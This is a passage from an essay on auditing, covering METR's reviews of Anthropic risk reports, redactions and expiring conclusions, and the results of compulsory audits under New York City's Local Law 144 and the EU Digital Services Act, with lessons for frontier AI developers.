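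The company may also fix the problem while the auditor is still writing. When Anthropic planned changes to its February report, for example, METR published one review of the original and another of the changes it expected, added an appendix on the differences, and recommended that readers start with the review of the original. METR (2026) did much the same for the sabotage report, reviewing the versions of 11 February and 3 March, and promised a further update if changes to the public version affected its views.

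Publishing both versions also helps when a reviewer's criticisms lead the company to rewrite its report, because the reviewer then ends up judging a document they helped to improve. During the work behind METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), both the review and Anthropic's report changed. The final report may be better for it, but it reveals less about how well the company reasons without help. Osterby's auditor should keep a list of every change made at Osterby's request, with the reason, and give it to the employers.

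### What the public may read

Some redactions leave readers less informed than others. METR's report on four developers, covering February and March 2026, opened by stating that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. Readers lose little when a report can say this. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and judged the redactions against four criteria, so readers at least knew that an outsider had seen what was missing.

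The autumn assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is the hard case, because the company's redactions prevent readers from retracing the reasoning. METR found it difficult even to describe some of the redactions without revealing what they covered.

A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter dated 4 December 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the unpublished material could help other developers go faster. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, including that the company was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. White accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called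 this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted the case for not publishing the material, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is stronger. The danger Anthropic describes comes from competitors reading the material, not from a committee reading it. Committees do leak, and their members may lack the expertise to interpret the data, but the company could let a few members and a technical adviser read the report in a secure room without taking copies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division for audits in general, with a summary or redacted version for the public and the full report for the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators.

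The public version has to be fair as well as safe. A company could publish the auditor's conclusion that its filters blocked 99% of attacks but redact the finding that staff had switched them off for a month. Readers of only the published part would be worse informed than people who had read nothing. The auditor should therefore approve both the summary and the full report, and be free to object publicly if the company quotes either misleadingly.

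### Who has to act on the findings

Publishing an audit's findings does not fix the problems it found. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* notes that AI audits are meant to hold organisations accountable but rarely succeed, and cites research that attributes this partly to auditors focusing more on what models produce than on how organisations work. Each finding needs a named person with the power to fix the problem, a deadline, and someone else to confirm the repair.

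At Osterby, the person who can act on a finding is often outside the company. Osterby can rebuild the name filter and test the three untested versions. But only the employer that deleted the instruction on career gaps can reconsider the applicants it rejected in the meantime, and the supplier has to provide details of the 11,000 requests. If an auditor sends the whole report only to Osterby's chief executive, Osterby will repair the name filter, but perhaps nothing else will get done. The employers' contract should say what happens if Osterby misses a deadline, for example that the employers may withhold payment or stop using the affected version.

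Some findings can't wait for the report. If the auditor discovers in March that any contractor can edit the ranking instructions, Osterby needs to know that day. American law has a stricter procedure for accountants who come across likely illegal acts at a listed company. They must make sure the board's audit committee knows. If a serious case goes uncorrected and the auditor formally reports this to the board, the company has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the auditor must do so if the company does not. A similar duty would help a frontier auditor who found a hidden danger, because the auditor would no longer have to choose between protecting the client and warning the public.

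### When the conclusion expires

An AI company can change its product the day after an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and want "living assessments, not stale PDFs". They propose that each conclusion list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true.

Some reports already do part of this. METR set a one-month assessment window, from 16 February to 16 March, for its study of four developers. In the 2025 sabotage report, by contrast, Anthropic argued that the conclusion also applied to future models within stated limits. That avoids repeating the work for every minor update, but the limits must be checkable. "Models that score no higher than this one on these five tests" would be specific enough, while "models of similar capability" is too vague.

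The August risk report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR's review of its misalignment section appeared 97 days later. By then the company had released newer models. A similar delay is common in financial auditing, where auditors often sign a company's accounts two or three months after the year ends. But an AI company's finances rarely change as much in three months as its models' abilities now can.

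For Osterby, the conditions could look like this:

| The conclusion assumes that… | How somebody would notice a change | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| the supplier has not replaced the model | A weekly comparison of its answers to fixed questions | All conclusions about scores lapse until the auditor retests |
| every employer sends the instruction on career gaps | An automatic check of the live instructions | The conclusion lapses for that employer |
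| recruiters see a list of the same length, in the same order | The release log and visits to employers | The auditor recalculates the shortlist ratio |
| no serious complaint or security breach has occurred | Employers' own records as well as Osterby's | The auditor reviews the affected part within two weeks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend reviewing AI systems at three speeds. Auditors look closely at slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident triggers an extra review. Automated monitoring covers things that can change quickly, such as a system's settings.

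Suppose the auditor leaves behind a program that submits 200 secret career-gap pairs through employers' logins every week. The audited version scores the two applications differently in 2% of pairs, or about four a week, and the program raises an alarm if ten or more differ. Chance alone would produce a false alarm about once in two and a half years. If a new version treated 8% of pairs differently, the program would have a 96% chance of raising the alarm in its first week. But it would miss a version that penalised older applicants, because none of its pairs test for age. The auditor still has to come back to check for problems the program can't detect.

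A conclusion can also turn out to have been wrong from the start. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months for contractor traffic, about 133 million exchanges, and it downgraded the verdict it had reached in February. Given the dates, the gap must have opened before the February report, and only the company's knowledge had changed since then. An expiry date doesn't help in such a case. Whoever issued the original conclusion has to withdraw or correct it and tell everyone who relied on it, so an auditor should keep a list of the people who received the report.

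When the criteria change between one year's audit and the next, the auditor should report the result under both versions for a year. Otherwise, readers may compare the two years' results as if the criteria had stayed the same. Anthropic's August report, for example, lists updated thresholds for two dangers, automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. There may be good reasons for the changes, but a company that was over the old threshold and is under the new one has not become safer as a result.

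### Signs that a report does not deserve reliance

A reader who receives an audit report, and can't see the auditor's files, can still check it for these faults:

- It doesn't name the versions, settings and dates that the auditor examined. This is close to fatal, because nobody can tell whether the conclusion applies to the product on sale.
- The conclusion is wider than the work. An auditor who compared the scores of men and women cannot certify that software is "fair" or "safe".
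- The auditor found "no evidence" of a problem, without explaining how likely the methods were to find one.
- Every piece of evidence passed through the company, and nothing came from a customer, a supplier or an unannounced check.
- The auditor agrees with the company's conclusion, but readers can't tell whether the reasons are the company's or the auditor's own.
- There are redactions, but no statement of whether the conclusion depends on what they hide.
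- Only a press release or the company's summary is available, and the auditor has not approved it.
- Problems from last year's report have disappeared without any account of who fixed them or how the auditor checked.
- The report has no end date and no list of changes that would cancel it.

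## Judging the results where audits were compulsory

Readers can already try those checks on real reports, because two laws have made companies publish them. New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and the first reports came out in late 2024. Under both laws, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

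### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or to choose staff for promotion. An independent auditor must examine the tool every year and calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer has to post a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

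The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool shortlists women at half the men's rate can comply by publishing that figure, though it may still be breaking anti-discrimination law. The city expected publicity to deter bias, with applicants avoiding unfair employers and employers avoiding unfair tools. The required audit does not cover age or disability.

If Osterby's ten customers hire in New York, the duty to get an audit falls on them, not on Osterby. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that interviews whoever tops Osterby's list therefore needs an audit, while one that treats the score as one of five equal factors does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules apply, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.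 *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, confirms that employers escape the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. It also describes state bills that would let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

#### Why a missing report need not mean a breach

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for the reports of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*).

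A rate of 5% doesn't prove mass disobedience, because the other 373 employers may have had lawful reasons for posting nothing. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. Some may never have heard of the law, or may have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count only the employers that comply, not those that break the law, because nobody knows how many it covers. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, and 6% if it covered 300.

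Asking the employers didn't settle the matter. Only 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for hiring in New York.

The study has limits of its own. Most of the sample came from companies that recruit Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants. The law had also been in force for only about four months at the time of the study.

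#### What the published audits contained

Nearly all the reports the students found were favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail the 80% test.

Employers have a good reason to withhold a bad result. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help applicants or federal regulators bring a case that would cost the employer much more. Several auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 of them get a ratio below 0.8. If the other 60 all publish but only four of the 40 do, the public sees 64 reports, and only 6% of them show a ratio below 0.8.

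Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a larger collection of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. The results look worse, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, but they are compatible with the earlier figure because each audit contains many ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are low, as in the students' sample, an audit with 30 independent ratios has about an even chance of including at least one low ratio. All the low ratios involved race, or race and sex together, so an auditor who tested only for sex would have passed every tool.

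Many of the better ratios are unreliable too. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *n* members of a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* further applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

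s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Suppose a tool selects 160 of 400 men and 140 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.875. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women, the ratio would be 1.42 if the tool selected them all, but only 0.58 if it rejected them all, because the women's selection rate would fall from 35% to 23%. In this kind of worst case, 70% of the ratios in the audits with enough data could be below 0.8. The study acknowledges that the worst case is unlikely, but the share was still 28% under a milder assumption about who the missing people were.

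The law lets auditors use invented "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. In one case the auditor generated the tool's scores with a random-number function, so readers could learn nothing about the tool from that audit. Employers may also pool their records with those of other employers using the same tool. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data in an employer's report, if any, came from that employer.

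#### The auditors' own account

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and a different team from the one behind *Going pro?* conducted interviews between July and December 2023 with 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. They sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published reports declined, so the least careful firms may be missing from the sample.

The interviewees disagreed about what independence meant. The law bars auditors with a financial stake in the employer or the result, but some employers had another department do the audit and argued that this counted as independent. Several auditors audited companies they already knew, and some sold advice on fixing the problems they found. One said this closeness improved the audit, because clients had to organise their data before anyone could check it. Others thought an independent auditor must not advise the client. Two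 of them sold consultancy themselves, so they declined to call themselves auditors.

Getting data was harder than analysing it. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often holds the records, and confidentiality agreements hindered access to them. One client had no information on applicants' sex and assumed an even split, since the US population is about half female. An auditor said the rules gave so little guidance on sampling that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

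The auditors interviewed did see some benefits. One client handed over its full data after the first results showed a problem, and another began to document its AI systems and give more of its staff a say in them. But these are the auditors' own impressions of their clients, and the study found no evidence that applicants were better off.

#### The audit of the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the responsible agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that staff told one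 caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

The city agency checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the publication of results. Nobody has confirmed those 17. The comparison shows that the agency's reviews were weak, but it doesn't cover employers that published nothing, since all 32 companies had published something.

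The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it had no list of covered employers, and its complaints line lost three in four test calls, so it would have seen little evidence either way. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. It refused to search for violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

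Yearly renewal was also inconsistent. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Nobody can say whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, because there is no reliable record of how these tools treated applicants before it took effect, and the audits published since then are a biased sample.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

The DSA avoids New York's problem of not knowing how many organizations the law covers. The European Commission designates each platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and publishes the list, so anyone can see whose report is missing. By December 2025, for example, the shopping site Temu and a pornography site had not published the reports due that year.

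Designated companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. Other duties cover advertising, complaints and recommender systems (the algorithms that choose which posts, videos or products a user sees). A platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations in plain language and offer at least one version that isn't based on profiling the user.

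*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) recounts that platforms' own transparency reports had long been unreliable and that researchers had called for someone to verify them. Under the DSA, an outside auditor verifies the reports every year, at the platform's expense. The auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance" (quoted from the Act in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024) and rate compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any rating other than "positive" must come with recommendations. The platform then has a month to report what it has done about them, and must justify any it rejects.

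The independence rules are more detailed than New York's. An auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The rules do not prevent the platform from replacing its auditor after a year.

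#### The results of each round

Two rounds of reports are complete. The opinions on individual duties in this table come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG also audits some of these platforms.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round | 2026 round, on 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 | Some still unpublished |
| Negative overall | 16 or 18, depending on who counts | 19 | No tally yet |
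| Individual duties rated positive | 72% | 79% | No tally yet |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% | No tally yet |
| Negative | 11% | 6% | No tally yet |

KPMG classes 16 of the 19 reports for 2024 (84%) as negative overall, while Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18. The two probably differ in how they treated auditors who declined to give an overall opinion. In 2025 the pornography site Stripchat got a clean report, and Snapchat got a positive one with comments. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

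In 2025, 83% of platforms received a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative. This is because a single failed duty is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 30 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would fail at least one 84% of the time. The overall opinion therefore hardly distinguishes a careless platform from a careful one, and readers need the opinions on individual duties.

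A platform's share of negative opinions depends on how people count them. Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative opinion in 2024, but it had the highest share in 2025. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty in the article, so one failure can be counted as several.

The auditors did find concrete faults. Platforms must tell people who report illegal content, without delay, what the platform decided and how they can appeal. In 2025, 43% of the opinions on this duty were negative, up from 15% the year before. An auditor can check compliance by comparing dates on a sample of notices, much as Osterby's auditor checked rejections.

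Between 13% and 25% of the audit opinions on each recommender system duty were negative in 2024, and none were in 2025. Auditors still complained that many platforms didn't explain how much weight each factor carries. These duties cover what platforms explain to users and the choices they offer them. A platform could pass all of them while its recommender kept showing teenagers videos about extreme dieting, because that risk falls under the separate duties on systemic risk.

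The auditors were much less definite on those duties. Only 32% of the 2025 opinions on identifying risks and 30% of those on reducing them were fully positive, compared with 87% of those on keeping the supporting documents.

#### Benchmarks and tests

The Act requires platforms to take "effective" measures against systemic risks but doesn't specify how effective they have to be. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that some auditors used benchmarks the platforms had defined. Illinois has the same weakness, since an auditor there judges a company against its own promises.

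*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first round of audits. Most auditors only checked that a platform had a documented process and had matched each risk with a countermeasure. For example, platforms must carry out an extra risk assessment before they launch any feature likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended a clearer policy on when to do this, but did not name a feature that should have been assessed, because that would have required deciding what counts as critical.

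Auditors also tested the platforms in different ways. They could examine a platform's controls, such as a weekly review of late replies to complaints, or its outcomes, such as how late the replies were. KPMG found that many reports did not consistently disclose which method the auditor had used for which duty. At the fashion retailer Zalando, the auditors never found the controls good enough to rely on, so they had to test outcomes too, and for some duties they still lacked the evidence to reach an opinion. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on a single duty, letting users label paid content, and found that their auditors had documented it in very different ways. A reader therefore can't safely conclude that a platform with a positive opinion does better than one whose opinion came with comments.

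Better criteria seem to help. The Commission published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies compared their own processes with them in the 2026 round. Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that age checks would drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and gave a negative opinion on protecting minors for the second year running. The auditor judged the substance of the safeguard and not only its paperwork, but Pornhub had kept its policy despite the previous year's negative opinion.

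#### Auditors who declined to conclude

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. They belong to an industry coalition, the European Contact Group, which advised auditors to withhold an opinion in many cases where the Commission was already investigating the same duty. The group explained that the Commission might have evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. In the 2024 round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on some or all of the duties on systemic risk. Albert cites a legal scholar, Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the Act permits this.

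An auditor who lacks evidence is right to say so, but someone else's investigation does not stop the auditor from examining the platform's records and reporting the findings. In practice, the advice left readers without an outside opinion on the platforms the regulator suspected most.

FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X in 2024, did not follow the advice. It gave negative opinions on parts of the risk duties even though the Commission was investigating them. Among other faults, X had treated its policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people only as a safeguard, without considering that the policy might also create risks. X also said it had assessed the risks from its use of data, but could not produce the assessment.

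X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the coalition. BDO gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. Changing auditors can be healthy, and some EU audit rules require it, but X followed the independence rules and still received a report that left out the most serious criticism. The rules limit how long an auditor may stay but do not protect it from early replacement.

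### Audit opinions beside the Commission's findings

The Commission investigates some of the same platforms with its own staff and legal powers, so its findings are a rough check on the auditors. Scott (2026) reports in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that by early December 2026 the Commission had imposed €870 million in fines under the Act, 86% of it on AliExpress and Temu.

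| Platform | What its auditors concluded | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2024: negative on parts of the risk duties. 2025: no negative opinion on any single duty, and no conclusion where the Commission was investigating | Fined it €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency duties |
| AliExpress | 2024: no conclusion on some or all of the risk duties | Fined it €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products |
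| Temu | No published report by December 2025 | Fined it about €200 million |
| TikTok | 2024: no conclusion on some or all of the risk duties | Announced a preliminary finding of breach in November 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram | 2024: no conclusion on some or all of the risk duties. 2025: no overall opinion | Announced a preliminary finding of breach against Meta |

The Commission fined X about a week after its second audit appeared, partly because X's public archive of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to use. A count of the audit's negative opinions on individual duties would have placed X among the best platforms in Europe. The auditor, BDO, did not contradict the Commission, because it had given no conclusion on the matters under investigation. Comparing platforms by their audits therefore requires counting missing opinions as well as negative ones.

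In most of these cases there was no audit opinion to compare with the Commission's finding, so we can't tell from them how often auditors are right. FTI's opinion on X's risk duties could be tested this way, but the Commission was still investigating those duties in December 2025. The Commission also picks its targets because it suspects them. To measure the auditors' accuracy, it would have to recheck a random sample of duties, including some that the auditors had passed, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

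It is just as unclear whether the audits have made platforms safer. The drop in negative opinions could mean that platforms improved, that they learned what paperwork auditors want, or that auditors became more lenient. Liberties, a European civil-liberties group, compared the first two sets of risk reports and found no meaningful change in how platforms dealt with threats to elections. Scott and Jahangir point out that the documents cover only how companies perform against the risks the Act lists, not whether they are keeping users safe.

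### What this experience means for frontier developers

The Illinois Act leaves companies less room to excuse themselves than Local Law 144 does, because it applies above a set amount of computing and revenue, while Local Law 144 applies according to how much weight staff give to a score. But companies don't always publish how much computing a model took. The state could prevent a small version of null compliance by publishing a list of the developers it considers covered, as the Commission does.

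A frontier developer could change auditors as easily as X did. Bans on financial interests would not have prevented X's change, since nobody has suggested that BDO held shares in X. A contract or law could require a new auditor to report whether each of its predecessor's negative findings still holds. It could also require an auditor to report the facts it finds while the company is under government investigation, even if the auditor leaves the legal conclusion to the government. Frontier developers are likely to be under investigation when the public most wants an audit.

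The evidence on competence is harder to apply to AI audits more broadly. A New York audit is mostly arithmetic on hiring records, yet some auditors used random numbers or guessed applicants' sex. That is discouraging for audits that must find abilities that may be hidden in a model. But small firms did many of the New York audits as cheap, narrow assignments, while a frontier developer can afford months of work by specialists. The DSA's auditors had large budgets and experienced staff, and their main difficulty was deciding what to measure a platform against.

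The results of these two laws can't show whether audits prevent catastrophes. Hiring tools make thousands of decisions a month and platforms handle millions of complaints, so their auditors can sample what has already gone wrong, whereas an auditor of frontier AI is looking for an event that may never have happened. New York and the EU also lack a comparable group of companies left out of the audits by chance, as half the factories in Gujarat were left out of the new system.

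The EU will soon audit one service from a frontier developer. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties. If the audit follows the timetable of earlier ones, the first report will probably appear in early 2028. It will cover matters such as illegal content and the protection of children on ChatGPT, but not the models that OpenAI uses only internally.
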